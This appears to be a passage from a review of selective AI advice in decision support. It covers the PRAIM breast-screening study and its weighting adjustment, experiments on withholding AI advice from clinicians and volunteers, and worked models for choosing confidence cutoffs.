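Radiologists in PRAIM chose the AI viewer or their usual one for each scan, so scans were not assigned at random, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read all the tagged scans in the AI viewer, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest. They did so because for part of the study the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a scan together, and because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other at the consensus conference.

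The control group, in which neither radiologist used the AI viewer, therefore had a higher share of difficult scans. The software rated 53% of the control group's scans as normal, compared with 59% in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues called the resulting bias severe and replaced their original analysis with one that weights the scans so that both groups have the same mix of radiologists and of tagged and untagged scans.

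If a pair of radiologists reads 90 tagged scans with the AI viewer and 10 without it, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 a weight of 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9. Pairs who almost always or almost never used the viewer contribute very little, so the adjusted result mostly describes radiologists who switched between reading with and without it.

| | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
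|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. They recalled 2.5% fewer women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

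Before the adjustment, there were 16% more recalls with AI, and after it there were slightly fewer. The extra tagged scans in the AI group can't explain this, because women with such scans seldom need a recall and would have lowered the group's raw rate. The change must come mostly from differences between radiologists. Those who used the software most often probably recalled more women anyway, so the claim that it adds no false alarms depends on the weighting having corrected for this properly.

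Several checks support the weighting. The gain in cancers found hardly changed when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, or used other statistical methods. They also ran a placebo analysis, which applied the same method where there was no real intervention and so should have shown no effect. It showed a difference of 0.8%, and they concluded that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from 9.9% lower to 11.6% higher, so bias could still account for much of the gain.

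One possible source of bias is that the main analysis only separates tagged from untagged scans, although untagged scans range from slightly doubtful to obviously suspicious. Among untagged scans, 3.7% in the AI group passed the upper cutoff, compared with 3.3% in the control group. If that gap persists when the same radiologists are compared, the AI group had more cancers to find. Radiologists may also have biased the result against the software by moving their most worrying scans to the usual viewer.

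The number of cancers found through alerts allows a rough check that does not depend on the weighting. One extra cancer per 1,000 women would be about 260 in a group of this size, and alerts led to the detection of 204. Even if radiologists would have missed all 204, something else must explain the rest, such as chance, remaining bias or more careful reading of the scans without a tag.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that might never have become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. The older software also found more of these early cancers but no more invasive ones. If the extra detections are useful, fewer women should develop cancer between screenings, which the follow-up was partly meant to measure.

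MASAI, a randomised trial that Eisemann and colleagues cite, reported a 20% higher detection rate with AI support. The trial used AI to assign each scan to one or two radiologists, so it is evidence for using AI in screening, but it did not test withholding AI advice on uncertain scans.

### Prompts on some scans or on every scan

No published comparison from PRAIM shows what radiologists would have done if the software had given an opinion on every scan. Psychologists at the University of Warwick have tested related questions on volunteers with no medical training, who searched mammograms for cancers the researchers had pasted in. One in ten images contained a cancer, which is rare for a laboratory experiment but about 16 times the rate in PRAIM. The difference matters because people miss more targets when targets are rarer. In an earlier experiment of this kind, volunteers missed 7% of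 targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of those that appeared in one in 100.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, ran four experiments with 152 volunteers in all. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy scans. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the aid suspected cancer. In the other two, every scan had a message, including messages that cancer was absent or unlikely.

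Volunteers missed more cancers when every scan had a message than when only some did, and their false-alarm rate was no different. The best version displayed "Cancer Present" on suspected cancers and nothing on the rest. This fits the idea that an explicit all-clear encourages people to stop searching early, while a blank leaves them to search for themselves. But when the message was the weaker "Cancer Likely" and appeared on only some scans, volunteers missed more of the cancers that the aid had flagged than of those it had not. This result fits the idea badly, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain it. Their study had no group working without any aid.

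In these experiments a blank always meant that the aid had found nothing, so it carried the same information as "Cancer Absent". With gated advice, the system stays silent because it is unsure, as in the experiments on other tasks that the next section describes. The laboratory result applies more directly to PRAIM's "normal" tag, which is an explicit all-clear. In the laboratory about one all-clear in 19 was wrong, whereas the known figure for the tag is one in 7,700. Discouraging a second look does much less harm when the advice is that reliable.

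### Advice after a first look, or on request

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) varied when the advice appeared. Red boxes marked suspicious areas, sometimes wrongly. In one experiment, 20 volunteers sometimes saw the boxes from the start and sometimes only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. They missed 29% of cancers when the boxes were there from the start and 21% when the boxes came afterwards, with no reliable difference in false alarms. Most of the benefit came from scans where the box was in the wrong place. Kunar doubts that the volunteers searched these scans again, because their second answers took only about half a second on average. She thinks it more likely that the box made them believe the software had found a cancer they had missed. They had to say only whether there was a cancer, not where,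 so some of these correct answers may have come from volunteers who never saw the cancer.

The PRAIM safety net also alerts radiologists only after they have read the scan, and American rules for the older software required them to read it unaided first. But when the box was right, volunteers missed 11% of cancers if it appeared afterwards and 6% if it was there from the start. Kunar suggests that people are less willing to change an answer once they have committed to it. Radiologists may have rejected some correct alerts in PRAIM for the same reason.

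People who expect a check may also search less carefully beforehand. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image on their first pass when they knew that the software's marks would follow. In her own experiment, any such loss was smaller than the benefit. PRAIM could not measure this loss, because a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed would be found only later.

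In another experiment, volunteers could ask for the boxes after their first answer. They asked on only 34% of scans, and hardly more often when a cancer was present. Compared with having the boxes from the start, they missed more cancers (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). The volunteers did not know which scans they needed help with, so leaving the choice to them mostly meant that they got less help.

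Radiologists in PRAIM had a similar choice when they picked a viewer. Those who switched to their usual viewer to read untagged scans still saved time with the software but lost the alerts that could catch their mistakes. The software flagged 3,140 scans in the control group as highly suspicious, but the radiologists reported them in a viewer that does not display the alerts.

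## Experiments in which AI advice was withheld

The alarm cases suggest two predictions about gated advice. If alert fatigue carries over, people should follow advice more readily when they get less of it. If people treat a gated system like an alarm, they may take the absence of advice to mean that nothing is wrong, when in fact the system's confidence was below the cutoff. PRAIM can't test either prediction, but in other experiments researchers controlled which advice people saw.

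### Advice withheld at random

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether less advice leads to more acceptance. Their 455 online volunteers each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest a retirement account or which credit card to choose. Every question had four or five options, two of which were sound. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether they had been right, as is common in medicine and finance.

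For 213 of them, the AI gave advice on all eight decisions. The other 242 saw the message "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third through the sixth. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice, and the AI always recommended a sound option that the participant had not chosen. The table gives the share of these recommendations that led people to switch to the AI's option.

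| | Advice on every decision | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice on randomly chosen decisions isolates the effect of selectivity. A confidence cutoff reduces the amount of advice, but the remaining advice is also more accurate and concerns easier cases, so any of these changes could explain a rise in acceptance. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they raise an alarm threshold. In this experiment, the advice was always correct and the decisions without it were no harder than the others, so neither accuracy nor difficulty could explain a difference between the groups.

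The "experts" were the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest. They did only slightly better on the first two decisions, before seeing any advice, picking a sound option 79% of the time compared with 74% for the rest. Participants' opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to the withholding, but their accuracy on these decisions did not. The effect was larger when the researchers set a stricter standard for counting someone as an expert, and it was no longer statistically significant when they relaxed it.

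Experts and non-experts responded significantly differently to selective advice. The p value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one, was 0.016 after adjustment for other factors, below the usual limit of 0.05. Neither the fall in acceptance among non-experts nor the rise among experts was significant on its own, though the rise was borderline, with a p value of about 0.07 implied by the paper's standard errors. Across all 455 people, acceptance was 64% with or without selective advice. Because the rise and fall offset each other, a company that tried selective advice on a mixed staff might wrongly conclude that it made no difference.

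### Fatigue, burden and the cost of silence

Withholding advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from accepting the AI's corrections less often over time. Early on, experts whose first answer was unsound accepted the correction 61% of the time in the selective group and 57% in the group that always got advice. After the first withheld decision, or the equivalent point for the other group, the rates were 67% and 41%. The drop in the group that always got advice looks like alert fatigue within a quarter of an hour, although none of the recommendations had been wrong.

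However, the experts may have thought that some recommendations were wrong. In the middle decisions, the AI twice recommended the other sound option to the always-advised group, even if they had already chosen a sound one. In the first six decisions, the AI's advice differed from these participants' choices three times on average, compared with only once for the selective group. A confident person who gets no feedback could easily mistake a recommendation of the other sound option for an error, which would make the decline a cry-wolf effect. Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts whose choices differed from the advice more often did not accept less advice later, but this check included only 55 always-advised experts.

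They attribute the result to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgement, an explanation similar to the overload account of hospital alerts. After the last decision, participants rated how demanding the AI's advice had been on a five-point scale. Experts who got selective advice rated it 2.1 on average, and those who always got advice rated it 2.6. This difference was significantly larger than among non-experts, who averaged 2.8 in both groups. In the middle four decisions, people in the selective group spent an average of 23 seconds on their final answers, compared with 43 seconds for those who always got advice.

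Lower burden can explain only a small part of the experts' 15-point rise. The paper estimates that it contributed 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2). The paper still attributes the effect to burden, because withholding had almost no effect in its statistical model once burden was included. But the model used a single estimate of this remaining effect for experts and non-experts, which would be close to zero anyway because the two groups moved in opposite directions. Participants also rated the burden after making all their decisions, so those who had come to like the advice may have remembered it as less demanding.

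The instructions may also have contributed. The selective group read that the AI gave advice only when it was highly valuable, and that this advice reflected "high-confidence, high-value input". The other group read that the AI advised on everything. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that experts in the two groups accepted advice about equally often after reading the instructions but before the AI first withheld advice. That comparison covers few decisions, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

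Withholding advice also led to worse answers on the four middle decisions, where 83% of the selective group's final answers were sound, compared with 91% in the group that always got advice. On the last two decisions, 87% of answers from experts in the selective group were sound, against 78% from experts in the other group, but about six points of that nine-point gap were already present in their first answers, before they saw any advice. Over all six decisions, experts in the selective group averaged 0.06 more sound decisions than experts who always got advice, which is practically nothing, while non-experts averaged 0.46 fewer than non-experts who always got advice.

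This experiment withheld only correct advice. A real cutoff should do less harm, because it withholds the advice most likely to be wrong. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what people do when advice is withheld on the hardest cases, or whether they notice that those are the cases without advice.

### Simulating a silent AI

Researchers have more often estimated the effect of withholding advice on hard cases than tested it. A team in Beijing, for example, had 40 clinicians look for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In the 8,000 readings with AI, its correct diagnoses fixed 833 mistakes and its wrong ones introduced 132. All 20 clinicians the team interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

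Clinicians did worse with the AI's diagnosis than without it in part of the middle range of its scores, where it was less certain. The team therefore proposed hiding the diagnoses that were more likely to mislead than to help. To estimate the effect, it replaced the clinicians' answers on those scans with the answers they had given without AI. By this estimate, hiding those diagnoses would have prevented about 55 of the 132 cases (41.7%) in which the AI misled a clinician.

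The calculation assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its advice decide exactly as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states.

### Silence about part of a diagnosis

The clinicians read descriptions of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot meet the body's needs. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of these or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics to remove fluid for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. For each patient, the clinicians estimated how likely each condition was and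 chose the treatments.

Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians nine cases, the first three without AI. On the other six, an AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant that the patient probably had it. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to a version in which a filter replaced the AI's bad predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Clinicians in the second group still saw the remaining scores for the same patient, and before starting they had to confirm that a missing score did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

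The researchers built the filter from the true diagnoses rather than using a confidence cutoff, so that they could study how clinicians respond when advice is withheld, without the errors a real filter would make. Several doctors had established those diagnoses from the patients' records. The filter held back 28 of the AI's 135 predictions for 45 patients. Only about one in ten of those 28 was right, compared with 91% of the other 107.

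The table covers only decisions about the 28 bad predictions. Asterisks mark significant differences from the clinicians' performance without AI.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Diagnoses that were right | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
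| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed in patients without them | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to give 42% of the needed treatments, 11 percentage points more than without AI and practically the same as clinicians who saw the wrong predictions. On these figures, gated advice would be expected to increase missed treatments at a hospital that had no AI before, but not at one that switched from always-on advice.

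The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, and withholding advice undid almost all the harm to it. Missed conditions rose by seven points, but the increase was not significant. The evidence that withholding advice leads to misses therefore comes mainly from the treatment decisions.

The order of the cases may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians who grew tired or less careful over the nine cases would have missed more treatments in both AI groups, and the two groups did miss about equally many. Clinicians were randomly assigned to a version of the AI, so the comparison between the two versions is more reliable than the comparison of either with no AI.

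### Why clinicians missed more

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the lack of AI advice as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. Or they may have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come easily to mind. A clinician who sees a score of 85 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think mostly about heart failure.

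If clinicians read silence as a "no", they would behave like someone who relies on an alarm's silence. They would miss the condition more often when it was present, but also diagnose it less often when it was absent. The diagnoses follow this pattern, with misses rising from 39% to 46% and wrong diagnoses falling from 28% to 21%. The clinicians' ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, measured by d′, stayed at about 0.9, so they had only become more reluctant to diagnose the condition.

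The treatment results fit less well, because missed treatments rose while unneeded ones stayed the same, and d′ fell from about 0.75 to 0.43. Clinicians' treatment choices should mostly follow from their diagnoses, so the mismatch may be noise. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 68% for unneeded treatments when predictions were withheld.

Availability bias would also produce more misses, so these figures can't separate the two explanations. A version of the experiment that hid all three scores could help, because if clinicians still missed more conditions, seeing the scores could not be the reason.

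Prior experience with decision-support software may matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used it in their practice, the share of needed treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without AI. Among the 78 who had used it, the share was two points higher. The researchers did not test the difference between the two groups for significance, and the clinicians who had used the software were also older and more often physicians.

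### What the filter leaves out

A confidence cutoff could not have selected these 28 predictions. Each was effectively a yes or a no, so a developer who knew that the AI was right only one time in ten on some group of cases could reverse its answers and be right nine times in ten. If a model's confidence scores are accurate, even its least confident yes-or-no predictions are right about half the time. Such predictions would mislead clinicians less often than the ones in this experiment did, so hiding them would prevent less harm.

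Developers can use something other than the AI's own confidence to find bad predictions. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, report that using "auditor" models to suppress these predictions can improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI. They are particularly concerned about predictions that are less accurate for certain groups of patients, because clinicians who trust the system may pass that unfairness on. A single confidence cutoff might miss these errors, just as it might miss patients unfamiliar to COMPOSER.

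Jabbour and colleagues' results on the other 107 predictions, which both groups of clinicians saw, favour withholding. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI. Those who saw every prediction were right 81% of the time, and those whose bad predictions the filter had removed were right 83% of the time. Both improvements were significant. The two-point gap between the groups fits the idea that people follow advice more readily when there is less of it, but it is small, and the researchers compared each group only with the clinicians' work without AI.

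Weighting the two sets of predictions by their size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. Withholding them gave the highest overall accuracy even though clinicians missed more treatments for the conditions where no prediction was shown.

Overall accuracy counts a missed treatment and an unneeded one equally. Jabbour and colleagues argue that missing a treatment may do more harm in these patients, partly because delayed antibiotics worsen severe infections. A hospital that agrees would need to know how many of its patients' needed treatments fall in cases where the AI shows no advice. If most do, the extra missed treatments could outweigh the gain in accuracy elsewhere.

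### Handing over the whole case

Clinicians in that experiment always saw at least some of the AI's opinions about a patient. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that left the whole decision to a person. The task was to tell whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. Heat and wind often set these cameras off, so about seven in ten pictures are empty.

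The system classified most pictures itself and, as in PRAIM, deferred to a person when its score fell between two cutoffs. The researchers chose cutoffs that deferred about 1% of pictures, which cut the estimated human work from 302 hours a month to about three. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and only 57.7% of those it deferred.

The experiment used 80 deferred pictures, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Each of 198 online volunteers judged all of them, 20 under each of four conditions. They were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the picture, and 61.9% when they also knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted, a significant improvement. Accuracy, calculated from the published averages, was about 59% when they saw both the deferral and the prediction, and a little under 57% when they saw the prediction but not the deferral.

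Bondi and colleagues found that seeing a correct prediction raised volunteers' accuracy by 5.1 points compared with seeing only the picture, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The same pictures tended to be difficult for both people and the model. Most volunteers already agreed with the model on pictures it got right, so its prediction could change few answers. Many were unsure about the pictures it got wrong, and unsure people were more likely to follow its prediction.

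If these two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right more than about 63% of the time. It was right on 57.7% of the pictures it deferred, so hiding its predictions there was slightly better than showing them.

Unlike Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, these volunteers did better when they knew the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the volunteers inferred that the picture was hard and concentrated more, but their study did not record how long people took. Jabbour's clinicians also noticed the difficulty, rating cases with withheld predictions 1.27 on a four-point difficulty scale and cases without AI 1.17, but this did not make them more accurate.

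The volunteers had no other predictions about the same picture to distract them, so the contrast somewhat supports availability bias as the explanation for the clinicians' misses. But the two experiments differ in nearly everything else, including the participants' skill and the task's difficulty. Bondi and colleagues also focused on accuracy, which can improve even if people overlook more animals, as long as they report fewer that aren't there. They don't expect their results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the other effects differed slightly for them.

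### Advice to do nothing

Withholding advice is different from advising someone to do nothing. In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder, 2022), volunteers decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. Some had a highly reliable AI that recommended betting or passing, some had a less reliable one, and some had no AI.

The AI's recommendations improved the volunteers' decisions, although the volunteers gave them too little weight. With the more reliable AI, the volunteers were more accurate and had a higher d′. They also followed its advice to pass more often (reliance, in alarm terms), but followed its advice to bet no more often (compliance).

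Elder concludes that the AI helped people in this task mainly by showing them when not to act. A system that displayed only its recommendations to bet would have hidden the advice that people used most. If it also had a confidence cutoff, a blank screen could have meant either that the AI advised against betting or that it was unsure.

The result may depend on the rewards, which encouraged risk. People who were already inclined to bet had more to learn from a recommendation to hold back. Where the usual choice is to do nothing, as for a doctor who would normally send a patient home, advice to act may be more useful.

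## Where to set the cutoff for AI advice

The best threshold for an alarm on its own is generally not the best one for the alarm and its operator together. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) used signal detection theory to model the two as imperfect detectors that watch the same process and make some of the same errors. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm the best mix of hits and false alarms, but in this model the combined performance depended heavily on how the operator monitored the process. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

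In the first section's worked example, with a base rate of 2%, a d′ of 2 and misses ten times as bad as false alarms, the best threshold for the detector alone is about 1.8, which produces about 47 alarms in 1,000 cases. If an operator checks each alarm, confirming 90% of the true ones and dismissing 90% of the false ones, a false alarm does a tenth of the damage on average. Assuming that checking takes no time or effort, the best threshold then falls to about 0.7. Counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 10, lowering the threshold from 1.8 to 0.7 with the operator in place reduces the total harm from 99 to 61.

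But the operator now has about 255 alarms to check instead of 47. If the extra work reduces the share of true alarms they confirm from 90% to below 69%, the lower threshold is worse than the original.

### The switch-point rule

The person decides every case, whether or not they see AI advice. Suppose they always follow the advice when they see it. If the advice is right with probability a and their own judgement is right with probability h, showing the advice changes the chance of a correct decision by a − h. The designer should therefore show the advice when a is larger than h and withhold it when a is smaller. *Beyond Accuracy* uses the term "switch point" for the confidence level at which a and h are equal.

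The rule requires calibrated confidence, meaning that advice given with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. It also requires the designer to know h for the cases in question. A person's overall accuracy is a poor substitute if the cases the AI is unsure about are also harder for people.

The paper gives a formula for how accurate the person and the AI would be together under this rule. It depends on the person's accuracy h, the AI's overall accuracy θ, and d, which measures how far apart the AI's confidence scores for its right and wrong answers lie, in standard deviations:

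Combined accuracy = h × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The first part of the sum covers the cases the person decides, and the second covers the correct advice they follow.

If a person is right 70% of the time, combining their judgment with an AI that is right 75% of the time and has a d of 1 gives an accuracy of about 80%. An AI that is right only 70% of the time but has a d of 2 raises this to about 84%. A designer who plans to show advice only above a confidence cutoff should therefore consider d as well as accuracy when choosing a model. If the person does no better than guessing, they should follow all the advice, and only the AI's accuracy matters.

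An experiment supports the importance of d. In it, 110 online volunteers judged which colour was most common among moving dots and saw an AI's prediction and confidence. They did better when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. But they saw the advice on every case, so the experiment did not test withholding it.

### A worked cutoff

Suppose an AI has advice on 1,000 cases. The cases fall into five equal groups, for which the AI's calibrated confidence is 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The person is right 70% of the time without the AI, and the AI alone would be right 75% of the time.

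With an advice cutoff of 75%, the person sees advice on 600 cases. If they always follow it, they get 150, 170 and 190 cases right in the three groups, or 510 in all. They decide the other 400 cases alone and get 280 right, for a total of 790 out of 1,000, or 79%. Lowering the cutoff to 65% adds advice on 200 cases, of which the AI gets 130 right and the person alone would get 140, so the total falls by 10. Raising it to 85% removes advice on 200 cases, of which the AI gets 150 right and the person alone gets 140, so the total also falls by 10.

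The table shows this calculation for each cutoff, along with two others in which people respond to the system less conveniently.

| Advice cutoff | Cases with advice | Accuracy of that advice | Right decisions if people always follow it | If they follow it at the rate 2a − 1 | If they always follow it but are 63% accurate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,000 | 75% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
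| 65% | 800 | 80% | 78.0% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| 75% | 600 | 85% | 79.0% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| 85% | 400 | 90% | 78.0% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| 95% | 200 | 95% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 69.4% |

The fifth column adds a version of the cry-wolf effect. It assumes that people follow advice at a rate of 2a − 1, where a is the average accuracy of the advice they see, so they ignore advice that is no better than a coin toss and always follow perfect advice. At a cutoff of 75%, the advice is right 85% of the time and people follow it 70% of the time. They get 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 70% = 80.5% of the 600 cases where they see advice right, or 483. Adding the 280 they get right alone gives a total of 763. At a cutoff of 85%, they follow 80% of the advice and get 344 of 400 cases right. They get 420 of the other 600 right alone, for a total of 764.

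The advice given with 75% confidence is still worth following, since it gains 7 cases when people follow it 70% of the time. But showing it lowers the average accuracy of the advice, so people follow the two more accurate groups of advice less often, which loses 8 cases. A cry-wolf effect therefore justifies a cutoff above the switch point only when showing weaker advice makes people trust stronger advice less.

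How far the cutoff should rise depends on how steeply the follow rate falls. If people followed advice at a rate equal to its accuracy, as many students did with alarms in the probability-matching experiments, the best cutoff would stay at 75%. People would then be right 77.7% of the time, compared with 77.2% at a cutoff of 85%.

In the last column, people always follow the advice but do worse than before on cases where they get none, for example because they take a blank screen as an all-clear. If their accuracy on those cases drops from 70% to 63%, the switch point also drops to 63%, and the best cutoff becomes 65%. Such a drop seems possible, since the clinicians missed more treatments after an AI withheld its predictions.

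The two effects shift the best cutoff in opposite directions. If both are present, a cutoff of 75% gives 73.5% and a cutoff of 65% gives 73.4%, so the best cutoff is again the one the simple rule gives.

Results also change little near the best cutoff. Whichever way people respond, a cutoff of 75% is never more than 0.4 points below the best setting in the table, while 65% can be 1.6 points below it and 85% can be 2.8 points below. A designer who doesn't know how people will respond therefore loses little by using the switch point. A trial would need nearly three million decisions at each cutoff to reliably detect the difference between 76.4% and 76.3%. Getting people to follow good advice matters far more, because the best result is 79.0% if they always follow it and 76.4% if they follow it at the reduced rate.

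### When one error is worse than the other

The example treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine or law. If missing an illness is ten times as bad as a needless test, the 9% limit from the first section applies to advice as well as alarms. A doctor should then order the test even if an AI is 85% confident that the patient is healthy, because the remaining 15% chance of illness is above the limit.

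Warnings and all-clears therefore need separate cutoffs when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose a miss does 10 units of harm and a needless action does 1, and the person catches 70% of real events and correctly clears 70% of the rest. If the AI gives a case a probability x of being an event, the person's expected harm without advice is 0.3 × (10x + 1 − x). Following an all-clear has an expected harm of 10x, which is lower only when x is below 4%. Following a warning has an expected harm of 1 − x, which is lower whenever x is above 19%. The system should therefore show an all-clear only when the AI is at least 96% sure there is no event, show a warning when the AI puts the probability of an event at 19% or more, and otherwise show nothing. If both errors did equal harm, both kinds of advice would need 70% confidence.

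A single cutoff on the AI's confidence can't produce this, because at a 19% risk the AI's most likely answer is still "no event". The breast-screening software in PRAIM uses separate cutoffs, although its developers did not base them on how harmful each type of error is.

The person deciding may also face consequences that the designer doesn't. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who decides whether to jail defendants before trial, and who gets into extra trouble if someone released against the algorithm's recommendation commits a crime. Suppose jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone who then offends are equally bad, and the extra penalty is as bad as either. When the algorithm recommends jail, the judge will then release only defendants whose risk is below 33%, rather than below 50%. A judge who puts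 the risk at 40%, after taking the recommendation into account, now jails a defendant they would otherwise have released.

If the algorithm gives no recommendation when it is unsure, the judge has nothing to contradict and can act on what they learned in the courtroom. The judge can also infer that the risk is neither very high nor very low. This argument for showing advice only above a cutoff has no parallel in the alarm literature, but it is a theoretical result.

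Some workplaces have the opposite problem. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who should switch to the AI's answer whenever their own confidence is below the AI's accuracy. If evaluators hold reliance on AI against the worker, the worker switches only when their confidence is lower still. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty is equivalent to ten percentage points of accuracy, a worker who is 75% sure keeps their own answer. Advice that is only slightly more likely to be right than the worker then has no effect. Raising the cutoff to hide it would lose nothing, but workers would still rely on the AI too little.

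### How advice differs from an alarm

An alarm's silence means that it found nothing, which is reassuring if its threshold is low, but missing AI advice means only that the AI's confidence was below the cutoff. In the example above, the AI would be right on only 60% of cases below a cutoff of 75%, compared with 75% of all cases. If those cases are hard for people too, missing advice is a reason to take more care, and habits learned from alarms would mislead them. A message that the AI's confidence is low may work better than a blank screen, as it did for the volunteers looking for animals in photographs, but it did not prevent the clinicians' missed treatments.

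Advice also differs from an alarm in that it proposes an answer rather than only drawing attention. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, from INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania, compared the two in chess, where computer recommendations are extremely accurate. About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, a program showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest they played without help.

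Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Showing them the best move helped most on that turn, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Only flagging the moment helped less on that turn, but players thought harder and played better in the moves that followed. Experts got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the flag alone, while weaker players got less.

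With gated advice, a similar after-effect could lower people's accuracy on the cases without advice. That would call for a lower cutoff, as in the last column of the table. But the after-effect may be much weaker in radiology, where each scan is unrelated to the last, than in chess, where a player who follows a computer's move must continue from a position they did not plan. A designer could also combine the two signals by recommending an answer when the AI is confident and flagging the case for extra care when it isn't.

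If nobody answers a true alarm, the event goes unattended, but a person who ignores correct advice still has their own judgement, which in the example is right 70% of the time. This is one reason the optimum is so flat.

Wrong advice can also take longer to discover than a false alarm. A nurse who goes to the bed usually finds out that the alarm was false, but someone who follows wrong financial or medical advice may not find out for years. Both the cry-wolf effect and justified distrust should therefore take longer to develop with advice.

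Advice shown only above a confidence cutoff is right much more often than most alarms. At a cutoff of 75%, the advice in the example is right 85% of the time. Students in the simulated chemical plant responded to nearly all red lights that were this accurate, so by that standard the advice should have no credibility problem.

Yet people do reject accurate advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. If a hit is the adoption of a correct answer and a false alarm the adoption of a wrong one, people distinguished correct from incorrect advice with a d′ of about 0.4, lower than that of Epic's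 first sepsis model at Michigan.

At those rates, showing people an opposing answer helps on balance whenever the AI is right in more than 37% of the disagreements, because people are somewhat more willing to accept correct answers than wrong ones. In the ten datasets the AI was right in about 62% of them. This would support a cutoff below the switch point if the rates held for uncertain advice alone, which is all that a cutoff hides, but they combine confident and uncertain advice. The volunteers who judged animal photographs on which the AI was unsure lost more from its wrong predictions than they gained from its right ones.

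Berger and colleagues recommend not showing advice. Instead, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and when they disagree, a second person decides. In the reanalysis this beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The comparison was a simulation that combined the recorded decisions of people who had worked without AI. A second person would have to judge 22% to 49% of the cases.

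### When the confidence score is wrong

The switch-point rule depends on accurate confidence scores, which many systems don't produce. If the AI in the worked example were overconfident by ten points, advice labelled 75% would be right only 65% of the time. Even if people always followed the advice, a cutoff at 75% would then give 73.0% correct decisions, while a cutoff at 85% would give 74.0%.

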